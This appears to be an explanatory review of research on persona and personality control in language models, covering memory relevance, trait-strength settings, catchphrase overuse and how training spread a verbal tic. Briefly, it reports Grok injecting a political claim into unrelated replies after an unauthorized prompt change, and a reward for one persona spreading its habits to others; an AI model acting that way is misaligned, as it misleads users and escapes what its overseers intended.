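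Models also use facts that they can recognise as inapplicable. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models questions such as what California's minimum wage was on a certain date, together with a true statement about a different year. On questions the models could answer correctly unaided, this statement led them to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time. The statement gave its own date, but when the researchers separately asked whether it applied to the question, the models recognised that it didn't in only 62.4% of cases. They chose the wrong answer on 20.3% of the questions where they did recognise the mismatch. The models were small, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and had to answer with a single letter, which left no room to check relevance first. The evidence concerns facts rather than personas, but the errors that models made despite recognising the mismatch are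 hard to describe as reasonable guesses about what the speaker meant.

Adding a statement with the correct answer cut the errors to 0.9%. Models may therefore rely on ill-fitting facts mostly when they lack better information. That would be consistent with GPT-4's caricatures, which were strongest on broad topics that left the content open, but no one has tested the connection.

Users disagree about how welcome personal references are. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where only one reply used memories about them. They preferred the reply with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. When the prompt told the model to personalize as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers had selected pairs in which memory made a large difference, so these replies aren't typical.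 Still, even a fact that looks relevant often fails to improve the answer. Automatic judges chose the personalized reply much more often than the users did, so a benchmark whose judge has the same tendency could miss some excessive personalization.

### Inferring relevance before using a fact

Grice's reasoning supports using a stated fact, but it also applies to the request. Someone who wanted energetic music would not normally ask for help falling asleep. Feng and colleagues turn this into a method called RP-Reasoner, which infers what the user wants before deciding whether a remembered preference should affect the reply:

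$$P(i \mid q, m) \propto P_{\text{user}}(q \mid i, m)\, P(i \mid m)$$

Here *m* is the stored memory, *q* is the request and *i* is a possible intention, such as wanting the preference ignored. The second-to-last factor is how likely a user with that intention is to phrase the request this way, and the last is how plausible the intention is given the memory alone.

A model can't calculate these probabilities directly, so RP-Reasoner uses rankings. For each possible intention, the model imagines the request that a user would ideally make and compares it with the real one. It ranks the intentions by how close the match is, ranks them again by plausibility, and picks the one with the lowest total. Suppose that a lover of rhythmic music asks for sleep audio:

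| Intention | Rank by wording | Rank by plausibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the preference | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Let it support the answer | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Let it dominate the answer | 3 | 1 | 4 |

These ranks are invented, but they show how the wording of a request can outweigh a strong preference. If the model had used only the memory, it would have recommended something with a beat.

When the prompt contained several preferences, models using RP-Reasoner handled all of them correctly in 24% of replies, compared with 6.7% under the best alternative, so most replies still had at least one mistake. The method also resolved about 80% of a set of failures from a large commercial assistant. Because that set contained only known failures, it can't be used to measure how often the method would spoil replies that were previously fine.

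Reminding the model to judge relevance reduced the share of fully correct replies on the commercial failures from 48.2% to 12.6%. Having the model judge relevance in a separate step seems to work better. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, models first reasoned about whether personal information was necessary, then answered. This check raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant references from 15.6 to 91 out of 100, but it did much less to stop personal information from narrowing the advice. The share of useful options that Haiku included rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%, compared with 83% when it knew nothing about the user.

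Another approach is to keep irrelevant facts out of the prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues tried passing on only memories whose text was similar enough to the question. The strictest setting cut leakage from 50% to 0%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. When another model chose the memories instead, leakage fell to 31%, and failures to use helpful memories rose from 19% to 27%.

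An identity instruction is harder to filter, because it normally accompanies every request. The closest comparison in these studies is the fixed user profile in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. Haiku scored 12 for avoiding irrelevant references when the profile was always present, and 99.6 when the system fetched memories only if it judged them necessary. The system probably fetched nothing for many of the questions, so the difference doesn't prove that models handle profiles worse than memories. But it suggests that a developer could keep Isla's name and manner in the prompt and supply her years at sea only when they are relevant to the question.

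### Grok in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, users of X asked Grok about a streaming service, video games and baseball, and received replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, an allegation that the country's government strongly denies. Newsday (2025) reported that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply on the same subject. xAI said an employee had made an unauthorized change that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

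If the change was meant for questions about South Africa, this was a scope error. Golbeck thought something similar, that somebody had hard-coded the answer and mistakenly made it come up far more often than intended. But the instruction may have been to raise the topic everywhere, in which case Grok was following it. DeepLearning.AI's *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that Grok wrote that its prompt required the perspective "even if the query is unrelated". Chatbots' accounts of their own instructions are unreliable, and xAI did not disclose how the employee had changed the model, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

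## Setting how strongly a trait shows

An instruction can apply to the right requests and still affect the responses too strongly. A developer who wants a mildly outgoing assistant might write "a bit extraverted", but a model may treat that much the same as "very extraverted".

Most research on setting trait strength uses the Big Five, psychology's standard set of personality traits: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (organization and reliability), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (kindness and cooperation) and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). In *Profile-LLM*, Dai, Shie and colleagues (2025) told Google's Gemma 3 27B that it was an assistant with "a bit" of a trait, with the trait, or with "very" much of it. The model then chose between four responses to everyday situations, two of them typical of people high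 in the trait. It chose an extraverted response 18% of the time with no personality prompt, 72% with "a bit", 78% with no qualifier and 90% with "very". "A bit" therefore produced three quarters of the increase that "very" did. For openness, "a bit" and "very" gave almost the same result (56% and 55%).

The scoring may make the effect look larger than it is. Each response counts as either extraverted or not, so a model with a slight but steady preference for sociable options would choose them nearly every time. The test measures how often the trait affects a choice, not how strongly it comes across in conversation.

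### Two ways to set the level

Specific Attribute Control, which Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) present in *SAC*, sets a trait at a level from 1 to 5 and describes each level with adjectives. It uses 16 narrower traits instead of the Big Five. Warmth at level 1 is "mildly warm, occasionally empathetic, reservedly caring", and at level 5 it is "extremely warm, deeply empathetic, overwhelmingly supportive". The method divides intensity into five dimensions:

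- Frequency is how often the behaviour occurs.
- Depth is how much thought and feeling goes into it.
- Threshold is how easily something triggers it.
- Effort is how hard the person works at it.
- Willingness is how ready the person is to do it.

A question about the frequency of warmth, for example, asks how often the model cheers people up, from 1 (never) to 5 (all the time). Chittem and colleagues set each trait to levels 1, 3 and 5 in GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked about all 16 traits each time. With three behaviours for each dimension, they asked each model 11,520 questions. The target trait generally scored well below the model's usual score when set to 1, close to it when set to 3 and well above it when set to 5.

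This is a weak test of graded control. The prompt sets the model's level to 5 and then requires it to answer with a number from 1 to 5, so a model could do well by repeating the number it was given. The test also left out levels 2 and 4, which would show whether the model can make finer distinctions.

*Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (Cho and Cheong, 2025) presents Big5-Scaler, a method that puts numeric trait scores in the persona prompt. For extraversion, the short prompt describes people with high scores as outgoing and enthusiastic, then gives the model a score, such as 70 out of 100. A longer version scores narrower facets of each trait, such as warmth and assertiveness. Cho and Cheong varied one trait from 0 to 90 in steps of ten, kept the other four at 50, and gave three small open models two standard personality questionnaires. The correlation between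 assigned and measured scores was generally above 0.85, with exceptions that included −0.24 for openness in Llama 3 8B with the short prompt.

### What a high correlation can hide

Correlation measures how consistently two sets of numbers rise together, but not whether they match. Suppose a model scores 0 for extraversion when the assigned value is below 50 and 100 otherwise. Over Cho and Cheong's ten levels, the correlation between its assigned and measured extraversion would be 0.87, even though the model can't be "somewhat" extraverted.

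Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, use a measure that avoids part of this problem. They call it gain, and it is the slope of the line that best fits the achieved values against the requested ones:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\sum_t (t - \bar{t})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sum_t (t - \bar{t})^2}$$

Here *t* is the requested level, *aₜ* is the level the model achieves, and a bar marks an average. A gain of 1 means that the output changes as much as the request does. The two-setting model has a gain of about 1.5, so it exaggerates the differences between levels. A model that is too intense by the same amount at every level also has a gain of 1, so gain does not detect this error.

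Kim and Khalid found the opposite error. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write replies with a requested emotional tone, from −1 (very unpleasant) to 1 (very pleasant), and used another model to score the results. The correlation between requested and scored tone was 0.94, but the gain was only 0.26, and requests for the most pleasant tone produced an average score of about 0.19. The training rewarded whichever of the model's own sample replies came closer to the target, and few of those samples expressed strong emotion. Requesting extreme tones more often and drawing more samples, with more variety among them, raised the gain to 0.40. The study covers emotional tone rather than personality and had no human readers, but it shows that models don't always overdo a request.

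Cho and Cheong report the size of the errors when they assigned all five traits at random, but not the gain. On a 100-point scale, the typical error was between 21 and 33 points, depending on the model and prompt. If the assigned scores were spread evenly, a model that ignored them and always scored 50 would have an error of about 30 points. Most combinations of model and prompt did little or no better than that. These figures don't distinguish overshooting from undershooting.

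### Traits that move together

Changing one trait can change others. In Chittem and colleagues' tests, more warmth came with less reserve and less distrust, and more dutifulness came with more orderliness. If this carries over to conversation, a developer who makes Isla warmer might also make her too ready to accept a student's wrong answer.

Chittem and colleagues interpret these shifts as a sign that models have a coherent, human-like personality structure. But they picked out the traits that changed most for each target trait, which would produce a list of traits that shift with it even if the typical shift were small. Their prompt also told the model that the adjustment might affect other traits.

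People's traits are correlated too, so the shifts are excessive only if they are larger than in humans. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) cites work by Petrov and colleagues in which correlations between personality traits were much stronger in models than in people. The simulated Americans' opinions on unrelated issues were also too closely correlated.

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) set the Big Five at nine levels, using 104 adjectives and qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". When they adjusted one trait at a time, the others stayed relatively stable, so spillover isn't inevitable. Control was weaker when they set all five at once. The median agreeableness score of Flan-PaLM 8B, a small Google model, ranged from 2.37 to 4.12 out of 5 when the prompt set only agreeableness, but from 2.88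 to 3.52 when it set every trait. A persona with several traits may therefore show each of them less accurately than tests of single traits suggest.

### From questionnaires to conversation

Cho and Cheong also had pairs of agents with random personality scores talk to each other for 20 turns. Judge models then decided which agent showed more of a given trait, or whether the two were equal. The judges were right 35 to 47% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Some pairs may have had similar scores, which would make the task harder, but the result is far weaker than the questionnaire correlations.

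But a model can evidently overact a persona in ways that don't help a judge recover the assigned scores. In one of the conversations, an agent called Alex had scores of 1 out of 10 for agreeableness and 0 for openness. Alex's first reply about animals included a deep sigh, a frown and an eye-roll, all written as stage directions.

Serapio-García and colleagues got better results with social media posts. In four larger models, the prompted level of a trait correlated with the level that a text-analysis tool detected in the posts, with average correlations of 0.68 to 0.82. Status updates may suit this kind of control because the model has no other task to complete. The tool could also have been picking up words copied from the prompt. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025), a separate study, found that 16% of the language patterns in its generated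 texts came from the prompts. It recommends simple high or low settings because most models struggle with finer differences.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that a persona can also change what a model reports about itself with little or inconsistent effect on its behaviour.

### How role and style change a trait

In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) tested how much the rest of the prompt matters. They had GPT-5.2 play a character with one of the Big Five traits or none, in one of three roles: a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer. They also told it to speak as emotionally or as rationally as possible, or gave no instruction about style. They generated 20 dialogues for each of the 54 combinations in both English and Japanese, for a total of 1,080 in each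 language. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated each trait from 1 to 5.

The table shows roughly how much of the variation in the English ratings each part of the prompt explains on its own. Combinations of the three explain some of the rest.

| Trait the judge rated | Trait instruction | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
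| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

Telling the model to be rational or emotional changed how conscientious it seemed far more than telling it to be "efficient, organized, planful, reliable, responsible, and thorough" did. The model may already seem conscientious by default, leaving little for the trait instruction to add.

When the prompt assigned neuroticism, however, every English chat dialogue got the maximum score of 5, even when the prompt also asked for a rational style. High scores were appropriate because the instruction described the character as anxious, self-pitying and unstable without any qualifier. But the lack of variation suggests that this trait can override other instructions.

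A style instruction can also create a personality that nobody assigned. In one dialogue, the character Alice had no assigned trait, only the instruction to be as emotional as possible. When her friend Mary offered a casual catch-up, Alice said she felt overwhelmed and lonely. By her third reply, she described thinking that nobody would notice if she disappeared, and Mary mentioned a crisis line. Alice could also have followed the instruction by being delighted about something. Emotional chats sounded less neurotic in Japanese than in English, although most results were similar in the two languages.

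Some of these effects are desirable. The characters seemed less open in the shop than in casual chat, and a customer buying a microwave has less reason to be imaginative. The appropriate level of a trait (*r* in the earlier notation) depends on the situation, but a fixed setting such as "openness: 70" doesn't specify how the trait should vary between a chat and a sale. The study tested only high levels of each trait, so it doesn't show how intermediate settings behave. It also had no human raters, and a second judge model agreed closely with the first on neuroticism (a correlation of 0.90) but much less on agreeableness (0.50).

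### Searching for the highest score

Dai and colleagues' main method, Profile-LLM, searches automatically for the persona description that produces the most of a trait. A model writes several profiles, each with a career, values, hobbies and habits. The target model answers multiple-choice questions under each profile, and the highest-scoring profiles become examples for the next round. For most traits the search ran for 25 rounds and tried 200 profiles. Its aim is to find

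$$Q^* = \arg\max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[s(x, M(Q \oplus x))\big]$$

Here *Q* is a profile, *x* is a question, and *M* is the target model's answer when it receives both. The score *s* is 1 if the answer is typical of people high in the trait and 0 otherwise. During the search, a profile also has to produce the same kind of answer when the question is reworded.

This formula doesn't penalize excess. The search always selects for higher scores, whereas a search for an appropriate level would minimize the distance between the score and *r*. In Llama-3.1-8B, this search raised the neuroticism score from 0.163 without a persona to 0.870, while the best existing prompt reached 0.434. One of its extraversion profiles would be tiring in ordinary conversation. It describes a "Joyful Ambassador" whose habits include "Joy Contagion" and whose hobbies turn every day into a celebration of life.

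The profiles for neuroticism became more dramatic as the search went on. GPT-4o's summaries of three randomly chosen profiles describe a mediator between feuding artists, then a negotiator in a hostage crisis, and finally a young rescuer in a high-rise building. Dai and colleagues see this as growing anxiety and self-doubt. But the summary of the negotiator mentions empathy and composure, which don't suggest neuroticism, so the search may have found dangerous situations rather than a more anxious character. These profiles are only an illustration, since there are just three of them.

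The paper's full title refers to "realistic" personality expression, but Dai and colleagues score only questionnaire answers. They report no human ratings and no test of whether the profiles lead to natural conversation. They suggest stopping the search early to get a milder trait, which worked better for openness, extraversion and neuroticism than for the two traits whose scores levelled off quickly. Someone still has to decide which score is right when using this method.

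### The missing comparison with people

None of these studies compares a model's writing with that of people who have the same personality scores. To do so, researchers could give people a personality questionnaire, collect their messages on ordinary topics, and have a model write about the same topics with each person's scores in its prompt. Readers who didn't know which texts people had written could then rate the traits in both. If they consistently rated the model's texts as more extraverted than those of equally extraverted people, that would be direct evidence of overexpression.

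Cho and Cheong used the scores of 17 real people, all graduate students, but compared only questionnaire results. The typical error was about 1.8, versus about 2.0 for randomly generated scores.

Serapio-García and colleagues found that, for the models they tested, questionnaire scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with the personality detected in posts, compared with 0.38 for people in an earlier study. They treat the higher figure as evidence that the questionnaires work well on models. It could also mean that a model's personality shows too consistently in what it writes, since people often post things that reveal little about them. However, the prompts covered trait levels from extremely low to extremely high, and a wider range of personalities tends to raise a correlation. Because the two groups were not matched, we can't tell from the difference in correlations which explanation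 is right.

Even a well-matched comparison would mainly help with simulated people. Isla's makers want a good tutor, not a typical curious person, so users' reactions may be a better guide to the right level. In *Vibe Check*, Rahman and Desai (2025) had 150 people plan a trip with an assistant that showed all five traits at a low, medium or high level. The medium version got the best ratings overall, but its lead over the high version was statistically significant only for intelligence and likeability, not for trust, enjoyment or willingness to use it. All five traits changed together, so the experiment can't show which traits users found excessive.

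## Catchphrases, sample phrases and announced traits

A setting such as "very extraverted" leaves the wording to the model, so developers who want more control often add sample phrases or a list of things the character tends to say. The model can copy these exactly. If the list is in the prompt for every reply, an occasional phrase can become a verbal tic, which the model repeats far more often than the context warrants.

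### How a habit gets onto the card

In *From Memory to Behavior*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a role-play system that covers every step from source dialogue to final score. It imitates six influencers on CMoney Forum, a Taiwanese site for investors, by writing short replies to their followers' comments. A language model first reads an influencer's old exchanges and makes notes on facts, speaking style and reactions to situations. Its instructions for the style notes are to record word choices and "verbal tics (catchphrases)", with the example of someone who often ends sentences with "Haha".

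Each note gets a confidence score, but the model isn't asked how often the habit occurs, and it works from one conversation at a time. A version of the prompt for fictional characters includes a worked example in which Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend, receives his name and joyfully shouts it twice. The sample answer records, with a confidence of 0.7, that he "repeats phrases or sentences when speaking". Anyone might repeat a new name out of joy, and one scene can't show whether he repeats himself at other times.

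A similar mistake reached the system's output. When a follower wrote a plain "Thank you", one simulated influencer asked, "Has that matter been taken care of?" The researchers traced this to a note about an unusual reply that made sense only for one follower, and fixed it by deleting the note.

*EvolvingWorld* (Zong, Guo et al., 2026) simulates characters from 57 books and keeps weak evidence about a character in a separate "hidden tracker" until enough has accumulated to change the profile. The system is designed to track how characters develop, but the same rule might help prevent overused catchphrases by keeping each one off the card until it had appeared in several scenes.

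Even a genuine catchphrase loses its context when it is listed on a card. In *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote cards for film characters that list personality, speech style and catchphrases. Harry Potter's catchphrases include "Expecto Patronum!" and "I solemnly swear that I am up to no good". In the stories, the first is a protective spell and the second opens a magic map. The card doesn't include these uses, so the model has to supply them from its knowledge of the films. It couldn't do that for an invented character such as Isla, the seafaring tutor.

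### From the card to the reply

For each new comment, Peng and colleagues' system retrieves the three most relevant notes of each kind. It then prompts the model to write a reply that maintains any specific language habits found in those notes. In one example, a follower calls the influencer beautiful inside and out. According to the top style note, the influencer frequently uses a thumbs-up and a heart when replying to fans, and the generated reply ends with both.

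Copying is easier to see when the model receives whole sample replies. Peng and colleagues tested a simpler version whose prompt contained nine of the influencer's real exchanges instead of notes. It often copied one of the old replies directly, even when the new comment called for a different answer.

A prompt can also limit a character's habits. Wang and colleagues ask for a line that is unmistakably in the character's voice, including "signature phrasing", but they add that a humorous character facing death should sound nervous or show courage instead of telling jokes. They argue that text-only evaluations often reward strict adherence to a persona, even though dropping the humour in a crisis may be more faithful to the character.

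### How a judge credits the phrase

Peng and colleagues' judge model looks for flaws in each reply and rates their severity from 1 to 5. A reply's score for style is

$$\text{score} = \max\Big(0,\ 100 - 5\sum_f v_f\Big)$$

where *v* is the severity of flaw *f*. A single flaw of severity 3 therefore costs 15 points.

The judge's list of style flaws has four entries: unsuitable vocabulary, unsuitable sentence structure, missing catchphrases, and "style dilution", meaning the reply lacks the persona's distinctive rhythm or warmth. No entry covers using a catchphrase too often. The judge may add other flaws under "other", but it is also instructed to treat anything in the persona notes as correct. A reply can therefore lose points for omitting an expected emoji, but probably won't for adding a listed one unnecessarily.

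The criteria suggest that this rewards overuse, but the scores don't include a count of how often each phrase appears. Some features of the test discourage overuse. A missing catchphrase counts as a flaw only if it should have appeared in that context, and the judge also sees the influencer's actual reply. Penalizing omissions also makes sense because the simpler systems showed too little of the influencer's style. When a follower wrote only "Hindsight", the influencer answered in one short sentence, but a model that had only a brief profile defended its record at length. With that profile alone, models averaged 46 out of 100 for style when imitating one of the influencers, compared with 59 for the full system.

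The human ratings are less clear. On a five-point scale, people rated the full system 3.64 for style and the version with real exchanges 3.72, a difference that is not significant. The judge scored the full system about four points higher out of 100 across the other five influencers. A judge that checks for listed habits might produce this pattern, but the researchers suggest that the human study was too small to detect fine differences.

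Listing verbal habits may not help much. Peng and colleagues also tested the system on fictional characters from CharacterEval, a Chinese role-play benchmark. When they removed the notes on style but kept those on facts and reactions, none of the four scores fell significantly, and three rose slightly.

The choice of test items also matters. GPT-4o-mini rated how much of the influencer's personal character each real reply showed, with high marks for strong emotion, humour and catchphrases. More than half of every influencer's replies scored low, including 87% of one influencer's. To cover all kinds of exchange, the researchers took up to 50 replies from each of three rating levels. For the influencer they studied most closely, a third of the test items therefore came from the top level, compared with 13% of the real replies. Real people evidently give plain answers much of the time, so a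 good score on this test doesn't show that a model will do the same.

### A simple measure of overuse

The missing count is easy to make. Divide the rate at which the model uses a phrase by the rate in the source:

$$\text{overuse} = \frac{n_m / T_m}{n_s / T_s}$$

Here *n* is the number of turns that contain the phrase and *T* is the total number of turns, with *m* for the model and *s* for the source. A value of 1 means the model uses the phrase as often as the character does.

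Suppose a ship's captain in a television series says "steady as she goes" in 6 of 300 lines, or 2%, and a chatbot playing the captain says it in 18 of 60 replies, or 30%. The chatbot overuses the phrase by a factor of 0.30 / 0.02 = 15.

Sorting the turns by situation shows where the excess comes from. Suppose the captain gives orders at the wheel in 20 of the 300 lines, and all six uses of the phrase are in those 20. If the chatbot gives such orders in 10 of its replies and uses the phrase in 3 of them, it matches the captain's rate in that situation, and the excess comes from its other replies.

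| Situation | Captain in the series | Chatbot | Overuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders at the wheel | 6 of 20 (30%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 1 |
| Everything else | 0 of 280 (0%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | Undefined |

At the wheel, the chatbot says "steady as she goes" exactly as often as the captain does. All of the excess is a scope error, because the chatbot also says it when someone asks about lunch. The captain never says it in reply to those questions, so the ratio is undefined and the raw counts are more useful.

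The measure is unreliable for rare phrases. If the captain had said the line once in 300, a single extra use in the source would halve the chatbot's score. The measure also needs a source, and Isla has none, so her makers would have to decide how often she should say "Ahoy!"

### Repetition without a list

A model can repeat itself even if nobody has given it a catchphrase. *PersonaArena* puts a character into an everyday scene with other simulated people, and its prompts include an instruction not to repeat recent behaviour. But when Qwen3-32B played Henry Long, a supermarket owner choosing tyres, it had him reach into his pocket for a small leather notebook five times in three rounds.

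The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B also repeated its lines. Playing Emma Butler, a woman at a tense family gathering, it gave the same reply to a former boyfriend and to her mother: "Do you think I'm being too quiet about my past?" Playing Caleb Black, a bank clerk choosing a phone, it mentioned "the envelope's precise placement" in six consecutive rounds. This may be because a model's own earlier lines act as sample phrases once they are in the conversation, but these cases can't confirm it.

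Henry's literary language also came from Qwen3-1.7B, which had him remark that another customer's "foot-tapping fades into the room's calibrated rhythm".

The larger models were more coherent but tended to reduce a character to one trait. Henry's profile describes him as pragmatic, thoughtful, hesitant and careful with time. GPT-5.1 had him choose his tyres quickly and then keep checking when the car would be ready. He also flattened a warranty sheet under his palm "as if marking territory". Caleb's profile mentions both value for money and other people's approval, but GPT-5.1 had him worry mainly about which phone would look better at work. According to the commentary on these cases, ordinary indecision is harder for models to portray than dramatic roles. The models did better with Olivia Washington, a songwriter who could work out a quarrel with a friend through her music.

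These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each fault is, and judging them depends on taste. The commentary praises GPT-5.1 for having Emma speak, beside the rose bushes, of "how quickly things could wither". Emma is an emotional person in an emotional scene, so the line suits her better than the rhythm of foot-tapping suits Henry. Some readers would still find it overwritten, and a criterion that rewards richness may favour it. The combined judges' scores for stable personality correlated at 0.56 with human ratings.

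### Saying the trait aloud

Telling a model not to name its traits, as *PersonaCUABench* does, doesn't always work. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, four models answered questions about their preferences and outlook. Each prompt assigned a score from 1 to 5 for a Big Five trait and ended the task with an instruction not to mention personality traits. Claude 3 Haiku sometimes mentioned them anyway. The researchers masked or removed these statements but did not report how many there were. The model dates from 2024, so this result shows that the fault can occur but is weak evidence about current systems.

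A model can also obey the ban and still talk about the trait. Human annotators marked the words that revealed each personality. In texts written for high agreeableness, common examples were "compassion", "empathy", "cooperation" and "kindness". For high conscientiousness, they included "responsibility", "organization" and "reliability". These words nearly define the traits, whereas a conscientious person might instead mention having packed two days early. But the annotators were looking for revealing words, so they may have focused on the most obvious ones.

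Some evaluation systems accept statements of this kind as evidence of a persona. *PersonaArena* ends a scene once the character has revealed enough about their background, personality, values, interests and experiences. A remark beginning "I like" satisfies the check for interests, as do consistent choices. The check doesn't directly affect the score. But because it counts announcing an interest and acting on it equally, it can't be used to tell whether a model announces interests too often.

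### In character at the right time

A reply can have all of a character's mannerisms and still be wrong for that point in the character's story. *ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests this with characters who change over the course of a novel. Harry Potter, for example, moves from wanting to punish wrongdoers to being able to forgive them. The researchers used language models to divide such changes into phases, each tied to a range of chapters, and then wrote questions that should get different answers in different phases. In one question, a former bully gets in touch ten years later and asks for help. Harry should refuse early in the story, hesitate later, and agree by the end.

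The full benchmark has 4,854 of these questions about 87 characters from 19 novels. Some place the character in a scene from the book, some in a new situation in its world, and others in a different era. The main test used 1,754 questions from five novels, for which human annotators had checked the character changes. A judge model compared the action and reasoning in each reply with a reference answer for that phase. It also assessed all the replies to a question together to check whether the character changed in the right direction.

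Six models each answered with six kinds of background information, including the character's name and the chapter alone, summaries of recent chapters, passages retrieved from the book, and an outline of how the character had changed so far. Every model scored highest overall with the outline, by 2.2 to 8.4 points out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 62.4 with the outline and 57.7 with the best alternative. The advantage was 0.5 points for scenes from the book and 7.7 points for situations outside its world, where no passage contains the answer.

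A hint about 40 times shorter than the full outline, naming only the type of change and the character's current phase, worked nearly as well for two of the three models that received it. The third model, which the researchers had trained on this task, improved only about half as much with the hint as with the full outline. An outline for a different character gave that model and one of the others no benefit, so the format alone doesn't explain the gains.

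Part of the outline's advantage comes from the benchmark's design. The same process produced both the outlines and the reference answers, so a model given the outline also receives the benchmark's interpretation of the character. Song and colleagues acknowledge that other interpretations are defensible.

Their training method addresses mannerisms by showing the model pairs of replies that are both in character but belong to neighbouring phases. In one pair, Don Quixote sounds chivalrous in both replies, but only in the correct one he softens his knightly pose and turns towards his family, as suits a man who has begun to repent. With the outline in the prompt, Qwen3-32B scored 50.1 before training and 60.4 after.

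"The right time" here means the right stage of the story. Each question is built around a decision that the trait should affect, so the questions don't test whether the trait comes up too often in conversation. A model playing Harry could bring up forgiveness in reply to unrelated questions and still do well.

### Advice from developers

Model developers also publish advice on prompts, based on experience with their own models and customers and usually without published experiments. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-4.1 (2025) warns that a model may repeat sample phrases word for word and sound repetitive, and recommends telling it to vary them. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) advises against trying to cover every case with rigid rules, but also against instructions too vague to guide the model.

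Emphatic wording can also make a model overdo an instruction. Anthropic's guidance for Claude Opus 4.5, also from 2025, describes that model as more responsive to the system prompt than earlier ones. Developers had used capital letters and phrases such as "you MUST" to make older models use a tool, but the same wording could make the newer model use it too often. Anthropic suggested ordinary wording instead. The warning concerned tools, but a line such as "ALWAYS greet the student with 'Ahoy!'" might have a similar effect on a persona.

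Newer models have since replaced the ones all of this advice was written for, and a prompt that suits one model may be too strong or too weak for the next. For Isla, a cautious first attempt might be: "You sometimes greet a new student with 'Ahoy', but not more than once in a conversation." Her makers could then count how often she says it.

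## How rewarding a persona in training spread its verbal habits

A model can also develop a verbal tic that no prompt mentions, because training rewarded it. The best-documented case is ChatGPT's habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for one optional personality and describes how the habit outlasted that personality.

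### The rise in creature words

One of the preset personalities ChatGPT users could choose was called Nerdy. Its system prompt described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who enjoys the world's strangeness and undercuts pretension with playful language. The parts of the prompt that OpenAI published don't mention goblins.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include both in their check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming.

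The creatures became harder to ignore with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Some users complained that "goblin" was turning up in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. This time OpenAI looked at where the mentions came from. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives the difference in frequency:

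$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} = \frac{26.68}{0.3415} \approx 78$$

On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. If other responses averaged an invented rate of 1 mention per 1,000 responses, Nerdy responses would average 78 per 1,000. Out of 100,000 responses, the 2,500 Nerdy ones would contain 195 mentions and the other 97,500 would contain about 98. A third of the mentions therefore appeared in responses to people who were not using the personality.

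The ratio alone doesn't show that training was responsible. People who choose a nerdy persona may talk more about fantasy games, and a prompt that asks for playful language might lead any model to mention goblins occasionally.

### What the reward favoured

OpenAI suspected that its personality training was amplifying the habit. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare replies to the same task that the model had produced during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the replies with either word higher.

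Comparing replies to the same task rules out the possibility that creatures and high scores appeared together only because some tasks tend to produce both. If the reward had been unrelated to creatures, replies that mentioned them should have scored higher in about half the datasets and lower in the rest. But the figure doesn't show how large the advantage was, or whether the word itself caused it. A reply that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and a reward for playfulness would favour it for those reasons.

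Reinforcement learning makes an entire rewarded reply more likely, including words that didn't affect its score. If playful replies mention goblins more often than dull ones, rewarding playfulness also makes the model mention goblins more often.

### How the habit left its persona

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without the prompt. This is compatible with the heavy concentration of mentions in Nerdy responses. If both invented rates doubled, to 156 and 2 per 1,000, most goblins would still come from Nerdy responses, but other users would see twice as many as before.

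A reward given under one persona can affect the others because the same parameters produce all of them. Let *y* be a rewarded reply to question *x* under the Nerdy prompt *c_N*, and let *y′* be a similar reply to another question *x′* under a different prompt *c′*. After one small training step, the probability of *y′* changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x', c') \approx \eta R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x', c') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c_N)$$

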